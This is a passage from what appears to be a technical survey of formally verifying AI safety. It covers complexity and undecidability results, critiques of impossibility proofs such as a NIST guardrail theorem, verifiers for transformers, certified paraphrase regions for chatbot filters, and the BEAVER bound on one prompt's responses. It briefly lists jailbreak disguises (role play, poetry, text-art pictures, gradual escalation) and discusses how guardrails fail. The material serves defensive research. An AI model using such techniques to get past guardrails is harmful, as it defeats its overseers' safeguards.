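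But this network is easy to check exactly, and a laptop can do it almost instantly. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a line in the plane of inputs. Thirty-two lines cut a plane into at most $1 + 32 + 496 = 529$ pieces, and the network is linear on each piece, so computing the output at the corners of the pieces is enough. The experiment shows how crude interval bounds can be on a network that wasn't trained to suit them. It doesn't show whether some other fast method would work.

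### Neural networks and transformers

Exact checking quickly gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Hidden units of this kind compute the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, and each is either on or off for a given input. Thirty-two units have $2^{32}$ possible on-off patterns, about 4 billion, and all of them can occur when there are 32 or more inputs. Once someone finds an input that violates the property, running the network on it confirms the violation quickly, but the number of patterns to search can double with every unit. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the standard result, by Katz and colleagues in 2017, that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Young's problem of ambiguous directives is in the same class, so a method that is fast in every case is very unlikely to exist for either problem.

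Finding a violation is NP-complete, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has evidence that is quick to check, which here is the violation. Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying the safety of AI policies in general is coNP-complete, even with some tolerance for error. Yao assumes an architecture expressive enough to represent any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, and requires the verdict to hold for the worst possible input.

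If the usual beliefs about NP are right, Yao's complexity result rules out a fast verifier that gives the right answer for every policy. It does not support Yao's further conclusion that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Under Yao's definition, a policy is perfectly safe if none of its outputs is harmful. A model that refuses every request meets this definition and is trivial to verify.

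Language models are transformers, a type of network in which each position in a text gathers information from other positions through a step called attention. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given encoder accepts any input at all. An encoder reads a whole input and returns one value, as a spam filter or a safety classifier does. Many verification tasks contain this question. For example, verifying that a classifier rejects every message with a malformed key means showing that it accepts no such message.

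The question is undecidable in general. Sälzer and colleagues construct encoders that accept exactly the inputs describing a valid solution to a tiling puzzle, and such puzzles can encode the halting problem. The encoders use attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions, and numbers that can grow with the length of the input. The question remains undecidable even when precision is limited to a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

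The question becomes decidable if there is a limit $n$ on the length of the input. It is then NP-complete if $n$ is written as a row of $n$ marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if $n$ is written in digits. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that a proposed solution can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The results differ partly because complexity is measured relative to the length of the problem statement. A limit of one million takes seven digits to write, but a violation can be a million tokens long, which is exponential in the number of digits. If $n$ is written as a row of marks, a violation is at most as long as the problem statement.

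Fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number has a set number of bits as on real hardware, also makes the question decidable, even without a limit on length. But with arbitrary encodings of position, the question is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. This proves that no fast general method exists for this case, without any assumption about NP.

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that the complexity is even higher for transformers with unique hard attention, where each attention step copies from exactly one position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input, or whether two of them accept the same inputs, is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the problem. A company would face the second question if it wanted to prove that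 a compressed classifier behaves exactly like the original.

This difficulty arises because a small transformer can describe a very long computation. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with $N$ can implement a counter that counts to $2^{2^N}$, and the shortest input it accepts can be about that long. For $N = 10$, that is $2^{1024}$, or roughly $10^{308}$ symbols.

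No deployed model will receive such an input, because it does not fit in a context window, the most text a model can process at once. With a fixed window, the relevant question is the bounded one that Sälzer and colleagues analyse. That question is still hard in the worst case, but the EXPSPACE proof no longer applies. Sälzer and colleagues also point out that existing verification methods for transformers are incomplete, so these theorems do not rule them out. Großmann, whose paper is otherwise pessimistic about alignment, likewise describes the results as worst-case ones that do not rule out verification for restricted systems or particular properties.

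### What finiteness changes

A deployed language model has finite precision, a finite context window and a maximum response length. It can receive only finitely many prompts and give only finitely many responses, so in principle a long enough computation would settle any question about whether they satisfy an oracle. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to it directly, as Agarwal acknowledges in the current version of the paper.

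The number of possible outputs is finite but far too large to check exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are $150{,}000^{32}$ sequences of 32 tokens, or about $10^{165}$. A computer that checked $10^{18}$ of them per second would need around $10^{140}$ years to check the outputs for one prompt, and there are more than $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

There are too many cases to list, but a proof doesn't have to list them all. Dafny, for example, can prove that an absolute value is never negative without trying every integer. Similarly, if a few hundred acceptable responses to one prompt have a total probability of 99%, adding up their probabilities proves that $P(p) \ge 0.99$ without checking the other $10^{165}$ responses.

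Pérez-Acle shows that, for ordinary programs, no shortcut can always replace the long computation. If the rule is only that a program must not open the safe within $T$ steps, running the program for $T$ steps settles the matter. For any checker that is always right, we can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finished well before $T$ steps, the program would have time to make the prediction false. The checker must therefore run for roughly $T$ steps on this program, so in the worst case it is no faster than running the program in a sandbox. For programs with $m$ bits of memory, the equivalent limit is about $2^m$ steps, and the checker itself needs more than roughly $m$ bits of memory.

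The proof uses a program that contains a copy of the checker. A language model's weights contain no such copy, and a single forward pass can't run a verifier much larger than the model. An agent that writes and executes code is closer to Pérez-Acle's setting, since it could obtain the verifier and write a program that calls it. But a gatekeeper doesn't have to be right about every program. Pérez-Acle also shows that it can use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing forbidden, if such a list exists, and refuse the rest. Few legitimate tasks require a program that runs its own safety checker and then acts contrary to the result.

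Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases were adversarial rather than typical. This is mildly encouraging, but random programs are not much like trained networks, and a safety verifier has to expect adversaries.

### Machines that always halt

Because verifying arbitrary models is undecidable, Melo and colleagues propose building models from components with proven properties, combined by operations that preserve those properties, rather than trying to verify a model after training. In particular, they want every system to halt after a limited number of steps. A network with a fixed number of layers always halts, and if its input has $L$ bits, somebody could in principle check all $2^L$ inputs against the judge. A language model that generates text until it produces an end-of-response token might never halt, so existing software limits the response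 length. An agent runs the model in a loop, so it might also never halt unless it has its own limit on its steps.

They recognise that "finite" is not enough. A limit should leave a number of steps closer to $2^{80}$ than to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, and perhaps 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. For everyday use, they suggest the much less demanding method of running the judge on every output and replacing any rejected output with a harmless default. This works for any model that halts, and it satisfies the judge by construction, like the email filter described earlier. However, whether the outputs are aligned then depends entirely on the judge. A filter that sees one reply at a time also can't enforce a requirement that compares replies, such as equal treatment of two groups.

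In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that a safety guarantee for a general AI system has to hold across all possible finite configurations, and that no algorithm can decide whether it does. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide a property of one fixed finite system, though the search can be PSPACE-hard. (PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.)

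The argument rests on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can even list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. The theorem is connected to halting because a finite structure can record a complete run of any program that halts, however long the run. The sentence "this is not a complete record of program $e$ halting" is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when $e$ never halts.

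This reply to Melo and colleagues mostly changes the question. Someone who deploys a model needs a guarantee for that model on its own hardware, not for every possible finite machine. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a system that rewrites itself may turn into any of these configurations. The paper represents self-modification as a function $\Phi$ that takes the code of one version and returns the code of the next. If $\Phi$ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status stays the same after $\Phi$ is applied. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

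That much is correct, but it doesn't follow, as Gumbau Mezquita infers, that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing its behaviour, just as Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. A system that alternates forever between two versions, both proved safe, never stops changing, yet the two proofs cover it permanently. More realistically, an operator can compute the next version's code, verify it as a fixed program, and only then let it run. This check can be done before the change, contrary to Gumbau Mezquita's claim, because $\Phi$ is computable and the new code is therefore available before anyone runs it. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that the check is decidable for a fixed finite system. It may require too much computation to be practical, and an operator who insists on proof will have to reject safe updates that the verifier can't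 handle. Verifying any single version involves the same problems, and the self-modification theorem does not add to them.

### Incompleteness and guardrails

Another argument starts from Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "a" have low complexity, while a million random letters almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Chaitin showed that any fixed, sound proof system has a limit on $n$ above which it can't prove $K(x) > n$ for any string $x$.

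Suppose a formal theory could prove, for arbitrarily large $n$, that some string $x$ has Kolmogorov complexity $K(x) > n$. A short program could then go through all possible proofs until it found one showing $K(x) > n$ for some $x$, and print that string. The program needs only a fixed search routine and the digits of $n$, so its length is about $c + \log_2 n$ bits for some constant $c$, which is less than $n$ when $n$ is large. The program would then be a description of $x$ shorter than $n$ bits, contradicting $K(x) > n$.

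Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies this to AI by letting $x$ encode an input, an output and a policy. Hasan shows that for large $n$, no fixed verifier can prove the statement "$x$ complies with the policy and $K(x) > n$". Hasan also assumes that a sizeable share of strings comply, which ensures that complex compliant cases exist, and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all of them.

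The conclusion goes further than the theorem. The verifier can't prove that $x$ is complex, but it doesn't need to prove that to check whether $x$ complies with a policy. For example, if a reply must contain none of the 3,294 Enron addresses, a string search can check a reply of a million random letters as easily as any other. Hasan also recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance for a checker to verify. This conflicts with the conclusion, because if a fixed checker can accept such proofs for complex outputs, it can certify those outputs.

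The best-publicised result of this type comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2026, NIST announced that Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist there, had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts (*Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*). The proof appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025).

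For a prompt $x$ that the policy forbids, Vassilev gives a true statement that no checker can verify: "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is of length > $n$". This statement is again about how compressible the prompt is, not about whether the policy forbids it. A rule that blocks all prompts containing the word "bomb" also blocks those whose complexity nobody can prove. A guardrail that blocks everything is finite and resists every attack, although it would be unusable because it also blocks permitted prompts.

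Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems with a finite context window, and its proof has a further gap. The proof allows for the case in which every forbidden prompt has a short program. The statement about $x$ is then false, but Vassilev still counts the checker's failure to prove it as confirming the theorem. This is a mistake because the theorem is about a true statement that the checker fails to prove.

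NIST's practical advice is still sound. It recommends constant red-teaming, continual updates to guardrails and preparation for quick recovery when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The best support for this advice is experience. Vassilev cites tests in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time, and lists ways to disguise a harmful request, such as role play, poetry, pictures made of text characters and gradual escalation over a conversation. These attacks exploit the gap between a guardrail's rules and the policy people intended, a gap that neither the announcement nor the theorem measures.

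### Which targets stay tractable

All of these results take the target as given. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication people and AI systems need in order to agree on one. In this model, $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about $M$ objectives until their estimates for each objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

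$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this lower bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Under stronger assumptions about how the agents revise their beliefs, the bound also grows in proportion to $D$, the number of distinct situations that an objective depends on.

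Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. The formula alone does not imply this, since a hundred objectives take only a hundred times as much work as one. The work becomes prohibitive if there are about as many objectives as situations, or if $D$ itself is astronomically large, as it is when a situation can be any conversation. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a short list of objectives and concentrating oversight on the situations where failure would be most dangerous, because no finite sample can cover all the rare ones.

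Corrigibility, roughly an agent's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off, is a candidate for such a short list. In companion work, Nayebi gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: defer to people, preserve the off switch, be truthful, keep side effects small, and do the task. No gain on the task can then compensate for a loss on a higher objective, and Nayebi proves that an agent which optimises these objectives is corrigible in a formal sense. Whether an arbitrary, possibly hacked agent will avoid catastrophe forever is still undecidable, by reduction from the halting problem, but auditing behaviour over a short horizon takes only polynomial time. The proof of corrigibility applies to an agent that actually optimises the five objectives, and training a language model on them would not establish that it does. "Truthful" and "small side effects" would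 also each need an oracle.

The table lists the main kinds of claim. "Decidable" means that some algorithm would always reach the right answer, given enough time.

| Claim to verify | Decidable? | What is feasible | What the verifier or developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs do | No | Proofs for particular programs; detecting a forbidden act when it happens | A verdict on every program |
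| What a program does in its first $T$ steps | Yes | Running it, if $T$ is small enough | Speed in the worst case, and anything after step $T$ |
| A simple numerical property of a ReLU network | Yes, but finding a violation is NP-complete | Exact checks for small networks, bounds for larger ones | Completeness or speed |
| Whether a fixed-width transformer accepts any input, of any length | Yes, but NEXPTIME-hard in general | Incomplete methods | Completeness |
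| A language model's satisfaction probability for one prompt | Yes, with a computable oracle and a length limit | Bounds, when a manageable number of responses carry most of the probability | The exact value |
| The same for every prompt that fits in the context window | Yes in principle | Testing a sample of prompts; proofs for restricted models or inputs | Coverage of all prompts, or generality of the model |
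| Every released reply passes a computable check | True by construction, with an output filter | One check per reply | Some useful replies, and requirements that compare replies |
| Safety of all future versions of a self-modifying system | Not in general | Verifying each version before it runs, if single versions are verifiable | Updates that the verifier cannot prove safe |
| "Not harmful", with no oracle | Not yet a precise question | Choosing an oracle and measuring its errors | Cases where the oracle and the intended meaning differ |

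## Proofs computed from the network's weights

Proofs about particular networks may still be possible even though verification is hard in the worst case, and anyone who has the weights can try to compute one. A verifier takes a set of inputs, such as every image that differs slightly from a given photograph, and calculates bounds on the network's outputs for all of them. If even the worst output within those bounds is acceptable, the property holds for the entire set, including infinitely many inputs that nobody tested.

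### Pushing a range through a network

The simplest method is interval arithmetic. Suppose a network has two inputs, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is at least $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$ and at most $0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$. A unit that computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ therefore returns a value in $[0, 0.3]$. Interval bound propagation repeats this for every unit, layer by layer.

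Those limits are exact, but an interval doesn't record where a number came from. The expression $x_1 - x_1$ is always 0, yet interval arithmetic puts it between $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ and $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The same error occurs in a network whenever an input reaches the output by two routes. If the output is $y = x_1 - h$, intervals give $[0.1, 0.6]$, but $y$ is actually the smaller of the two inputs, so its true range is $[0.3, 0.5]$. A verifier that uses only intervals can't prove that $y \ge 0.2$, although it is true. The errors build up with depth. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) note in *NLP verification*, a study of proofs about text classifiers, that interval bounds typically fail to certify anything useful beyond about ten layers.

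A linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. ReLU has a bend at zero, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. With $z = x_1 - x_2$ between $-0.1$ and 0.3, the line that joins the two ends of the curve gives $h \le 0.75z + 0.075$, and therefore

$$y \;\ge\; x_1 - 0.75(x_1 - x_2) - 0.075 \;=\; 0.25x_1 + 0.75x_2 - 0.075 \;\ge\; 0.25.$$

Part of $x_1$ cancels, and the proof that $y \ge 0.2$ succeeds. For the upper bound on $y$, we can use $h \ge \alpha z$, which holds for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 gives $y \le 0.6$, and a slope of 1 gives the exact limit, $y \le 0.5$. A large network has many such slopes, and the verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. α,β-CROWN won the contest described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

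If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases, a method called branch-and-bound. Where $x_1 \ge x_2$, the unit is on and $y = x_2$, which is at least 0.3. Where $x_1 < x_2$, the unit is off and $y = x_1$, which is at least 0.4. So $y \ge 0.3$ everywhere, which is the best possible bound. Each further split can double the number of cases, but the verifier doesn't need to split on units that stay on or stay off throughout the region.

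### Why attention makes the bounds loose

Attention multiplies uncertain values by each other, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them by fixed weights. Each position in the text produces a query vector and a key vector. The score between two positions is the product of one's query and the other's key, and a change in the wording can alter both.

The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer takes a weighted average of further vectors. With two positions whose scores each lie between $-1$ and 1, either weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. If both positions hold the value 1, the weighted average is always 1, because the weights add up to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent, so it puts the average between 0.24 and 1.76, and the analysis of the next layer has to start from that range.

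Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first verifier for transformers with self-attention. They derived formulas that directly give linear bounds on products of uncertain values. An earlier approach searched for such bounds by gradient descent, which takes too long when a network contains so many products. Because each position's output depends on every position's input, Shi and Zhang's method carries bounds forward through the attention layers, then uses them to tighten bounds that it computes backwards through the other layers. The result is a guarantee that the correct label scores higher than the alternatives while the input vectors move within a small region.

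Bonaert and colleagues followed in 2021 with DeepT, which uses shapes called zonotopes. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. If $x_1 = 0.5 + 0.1e$, where $e$ is between $-1$ and 1, then $x_1 - x_1$ is exactly 0 because the two $e$ terms cancel. According to Casadio and colleagues, DeepT could certify larger regions and handle much larger networks than Shi and colleagues' method.

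DeepT was designed to prove that replacing words with synonyms doesn't change a transformer's label. A word enters a transformer as a vector, and synonyms often have nearby vectors. If the verifier proves that the label is constant throughout a region around the original vector, no synonym whose vector lies in that region can change it. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) looks for the largest such region and considers only encoders. Replacing a word with a near-synonym can still change the right answer. Casadio and colleagues mention a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where changing "good" to "best" can alter the correct label. When it does, a proof that the network's label stays the same shows that the network is wrong on at least one version.

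Some proofs about text concern properties other than stability. Casadio and colleagues describe work by Welbl and colleagues, who verified that a model does not become more confident as words are removed from its input. This property rules out one kind of baseless confidence and is a reasonable requirement for any model that reads text.

Much of the later research has aimed at tighter bounds. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) compares four ways of enclosing softmax between linear functions, on three attention-based networks that recognise handwritten digits and a transformer that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tighter intervals than earlier methods, with a larger advantage in deeper networks.

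### The size of current problems

The annual competition gives a fair picture of what general-purpose verifiers attempt. In 2026, thirteen tools faced up to 3,618 problems on 553 networks. These four sets of problems show the range:

| Network | Parameters | What varies | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 numbers that represent a sentence | The class is the same throughout a box |
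| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | All 3,072 colour values of a small photograph, by up to 1/255 each | The label does not change |
| Image generators, some with transformers | 500,000–68 million | 5 numbers that control the picture | A car appears at about the requested distance |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | The label does not change |

Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but it has no attention, and some of its verification problems change only a single pixel. The transformers have two or three layers, and their designers kept them small because attention is hard to verify. The designers also replaced the usual normalisation step and left out images for which an attack succeeded or a basic method already gave a proof. The transformers classify only about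 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list the same two transformers in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, so this part of the contest did not get harder in 2026.

Competition rules partly explain the networks' small sizes. A tool has 100 seconds for each transformer problem and at most one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, so a company with a data centre could verify larger networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) borrows methods that developers use to split the training of large models across many processors.

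Another way to reach larger models is to prove less about them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers BERT-tiny, a very small encoder, and models of about GPT-2's size, but its certificates concern individual attention heads, the units that compute attention scores. For example, it can certify that a head gives a particular token the highest score for every input in a region. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the proof can skip it and avoid one source of looseness. The tightness of the bounds also depends on the region's shape. Bounds over a ball of radius 0.002 around the input were too loose to distinguish two heads in BERT-tiny, but bounds over regions fitted to sets of five paraphrases distinguished them.

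Provable stability involves a loss of accuracy even in image classifiers without attention. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to be easy to verify. On one standard set of photographs, the best of them classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, but was provably correct under every change of up to 2/255 per colour value for only 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, which are still small, the figures for the same design fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN did not finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

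Tools can also express a growing range of properties. In 2026 the competition introduced a specification language in which one statement can refer to several runs of the same network. This is needed for requirements that compare two inputs, such as fairness.

A proof is only as reliable as the program that finds it. The second-place tool, vibecheck, was written largely by an AI, Claude Code, in two months. Verifiers can have bugs whoever writes them, so the organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give only 10 for a right one. Some problems have answers known in advance, such as 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks. Rounding is a subtler problem. Many tools model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the model could fail on the actual hardware. The organisers found no general remedy, so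 they chose one software version and one tolerance for judging borderline cases.

### From regions to paraphrases

The regions described so far are geometric, and a small shift in a vector has no obvious meaning in English. Casadio and colleagues tried to construct regions that correspond to different ways of saying the same thing. They chose two tasks for a classifier that would screen messages before they reach a chatbot.

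In one task, the classifier must recognise questions such as "Are you a robot?", since new laws require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The R-U-A-Robot dataset has 6,800 examples, and half of them are such questions, counting the ambiguous ones. In the other task, the classifier must recognise medical questions so that the chatbot can avoid giving dangerous advice. That dataset has 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 others.

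The procedure starts with one sentence, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" Software generates variants with typos or with missing or reordered words, and a language model rephrases the sentence. An embedding model maps each variant to a point in a 30-dimensional space. The researchers rotate the axes so that a box will fit the points more tightly, then draw the smallest box that contains them all. A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The classifier, which has a single hidden layer of 128 units, is the source of the competition's safeNLP problems.

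A simpler choice would be a cube of fixed size around each sentence. The verifier succeeded for up to 99.6% of cubes that extended 0.005 in each direction, but these were so small that they might contain no sentence except the original. Cubes ten times as wide, which have $10^{30}$ times the volume in 30 dimensions, contained up to 48% of a fresh set of generated variants, but the verifier succeeded for at most 5% of the cubes. A high verification rate can therefore mean very little, and Casadio and colleagues are right to ask researchers to always report how many unseen sentences the regions contain.

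Boxes fitted to variants did better. They contained up to 47.7% of the fresh variants, about as many as the large cubes, and the verifier Marabou verified up to 66.8% of some kinds of box. Training the classifier on the worst points found inside the boxes raised the best rate to 83.5% for medical questions, while the best rate for questions about being a robot was 45.9%. Adding the variants to the training data as ordinary examples made the proofs less likely to succeed, so the choice of worst points appears to matter.

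### What a verified region contains

The proof covers every point in the box, but most points in the embedding space correspond to no sentence. Nobody can list the sentences whose vectors fall in the box, because the embedding model maps sentences to vectors and not the reverse. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap, a term they use more broadly for cases in which sentences with different meanings have nearby vectors.

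A wrong sentence can get into a box when a variant changes the original's meaning. In the researchers' example, a language model asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which does not ask whether the speaker is human. If the researchers use this variant to draw the box, they will prove that the classifier treats it as if it asked that question. Two people who checked 290 pairs of originals and variants judged that roughly 88% and 85% of the variants kept the right label, but they agreed poorly about which ones.

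The researchers counted the boxes that contained a known sentence from the wrong class. The rate was at most 0.09%, and it was above zero only for the robot questions. For instance, "You a liar" fell inside a box of questions about being a robot. The low rate is somewhat reassuring, but the test can only find wrong sentences that somebody has already collected or generated, and an attacker would search for others.

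The harm such a sentence does depends on the label. A harmless question inside a box certified as medical gets an unnecessary refusal, while a dangerous message inside a box certified as safe gets through with that certification. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the class that the filter should catch.

The proof also does not cover sentences outside the boxes. In their later experiments, the best classifier's verified boxes contained 70.6% of the generated variants of medical questions and 21.7% of the variants of robot questions. The classifier may well be right about the remaining variants, but the proof does not guarantee it. A fixed list of variants can be checked without a proof by running the classifier on each one. The proof adds coverage of unlisted sentences that fall inside a verified box.

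Marabou analysed only the small classifier that reads the vectors, not the embedding model that produces them. The researchers tried embedding models with 22 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They estimate that the best verifiers can handle tens of millions of parameters, while even the basic version of BERT, an encoder from 2018, has 110 million. They propose putting the small classifier in front of a large language model and sending any medical question the classifier catches to a system with fixed rules. This could be useful, but the guarantee would cover only the classifier's label, not anything the language model writes.

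### Why the method stops at labels

About the strongest semantic property this approach can currently prove is that a small model's classification stays the same when the input is reworded in limited ways. Randomised smoothing works on bigger models, including the chat model Alpaca, by adding noise to many copies of the input and taking a majority vote of the model's outputs. Its guarantee applies to the vote rather than to the original model, and has a small chance of being wrong.

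Faster verifiers would help with large networks, but generated text is also harder to verify than a classifier's label. The label depends on which of a few scores is highest, so the verifier only has to show that one score stays above the others. A reply is a long series of choices, and small uncertainties multiply. Suppose a verifier could show that, for every rewording of a prompt, each of the 50 tokens in a particular reply has a probability between 0.8 and 1. Those bounds are fairly tight for a single token, but they allow the whole reply any probability from 0.000014 to 1.

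The verifier would also have to follow many different replies. Two rewordings of a question can lead to good answers with hardly a sentence in common, so it is no longer right to require that the output stay the same. An oracle has to supply the property instead, and its verdict can depend on a single token far into the text. Much of this difficulty comes from covering many prompts at once. With one fixed prompt, the model's next-token probabilities at each step are definite numbers that a computer can calculate.

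## Sound bounds on the responses to one prompt

The possible responses to one prompt form a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds one token, and each node is an opening that some responses share. A node's probability is the product of the next-token probabilities on the path from the root. One forward pass at a node gives the probabilities of all its children, which add up to the node's own. So if an opening has probability 0.1, the complete responses that begin with it have a total probability of 0.1, however many there are (as long as generation always ends, which a length limit ensures). A verifier can therefore compute the total probability of the responses it has not explored.

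Suppose a verifier has explored part of the tree and found that the complete responses that satisfy the oracle have a total probability of 0.7, while those that violate it have 0.2. The remaining 0.1 belongs to openings it has not yet explored. The satisfaction probability $P(p)$ therefore lies between 0.7, if all the unexplored responses violate the oracle, and 0.8, if they all satisfy it. If the requirement is $P(p) \ge 0.9$, the verifier can stop and certify the prompt as risky, because further search cannot raise the upper bound. If the requirement is $P(p) \ge 0.75$, it must continue, because 0.75 lies between the two bounds.

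Several methods rely on this accounting. They differ in which branches they explore first and in what they do with the unexplored remainder.

### How BEAVER searches the tree

BEAVER, the verifier of Wadhwa and colleagues, stores the explored part of the tree in a token trie, a data structure that records each opening once, along with its probability. The leaves of the trie make up the frontier, which BEAVER sorts into satisfying responses, violating responses and unresolved leaves. The search goes as follows:

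1. Start with the empty response as the only leaf. It is unresolved and has probability 1, so the bounds on $P(p)$ are 0 and 1.
2. Pick the most probable unresolved leaf.
3. If the leaf is an unfinished opening, run one forward pass and add a child for each possible next token. The bounds stay the same, because the children divide up their parent's probability.
4. If the leaf is a complete response, run the oracle on it. A satisfying response raises the lower bound by its probability, and a violating one reduces the upper bound by its probability.
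5. Repeat from step 2 until every unresolved leaf has probability at most $\varepsilon$, a tolerance that the user chooses, or until the budget of forward passes runs out.

The bounds are valid after every step, so stopping early gives a wider interval but never a false one.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with their shell-command model and its ban on `rm`, `chmod` and `/etc/passwd`. The user asks to see all the files in the current directory, and the tolerance is 0.08.

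| Forward passes so far | What BEAVER has just done | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expanded the empty response into `ls` (0.60), `echo` (0.15), `rm` (0.12) and three others (0.13 in total) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Expanded `ls` and `ls -la`; accepted the finished commands `ls -la` (0.30) and `ls` (0.18) | 0.48 | 1 |
| 7 | Expanded `echo`, `rm`, `echo ~` and `rm -rf`; accepted `echo ~` (0.10) | 0.58 | 1 |
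| 8 | Expanded `rm -rf /home`; rejected the finished command (0.09) | 0.58 | 0.91 |

No remaining leaf has a probability above 0.06, so BEAVER stops. The interval from 0.58 to 0.91 contains 0.9, so the prompt remains undecided. One of the unresolved leaves is `chmod`, with probability 0.05. Every command that starts with `chmod` violates the rule, but the upper bound still includes its probability. When violations are permanent, BEAVER can avoid this by running the oracle on unfinished responses too. It then rejects `rm` and `chmod` as soon as they appear, which saves three forward passes. The upper bound falls to $1 - 0.12 - 0.05 = 0.83$, which is below 0.9, so the prompt is provably risky.

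Wadhwa and colleagues prove that picking the most probable leaf first takes the fewest forward passes to reach a given tolerance $\varepsilon$. Any verifier that works through the tree one forward pass at a time must expand every opening with a probability above $\varepsilon$, because skipping one would leave more than $\varepsilon$ of the probability unresolved. A child is never more probable than its parent, so BEAVER expands all of these openings before any others and then stops. It therefore uses exactly one forward pass for each opening with a probability above $\varepsilon$, or eight in the example.

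The theorem's optimality is limited. The tolerance applies to each unresolved leaf, not to their sum, so in the example a tolerance of 0.08 leaves an interval 0.33 wide. The theorem also doesn't guarantee the quickest verdict, because a search that targeted likely violations might prove a prompt risky sooner. Its count of forward passes assumes a verifier that judges only complete responses, which is why the early check needed only five. In practice, the rule was more efficient than two alternatives that Wadhwa and colleagues tried on two models. One alternative picks leaves at random in proportion to their probability, and the other favours branches where violations have already been found. They needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many forward passes, and the number of prompts they proved risky differed by at most two out of 300.

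A real vocabulary would give each node up to 150,000 children. BEAVER keeps at most the 500 likeliest tokens at each expansion, and fewer if these already cover 99% of the probability. It also keeps at most 10,000 unresolved leaves. Whatever it discards still counts towards the upper bound, as if it satisfied the oracle, so the interval remains sound. The discarded share averaged 2.4% or less on each of the tasks below.

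### What BEAVER certified

The tests used five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. There were three tasks with 300 prompts each:

- **Privacy.** The prompt lists five people with their email addresses, then gives a sixth name for the model to complete.
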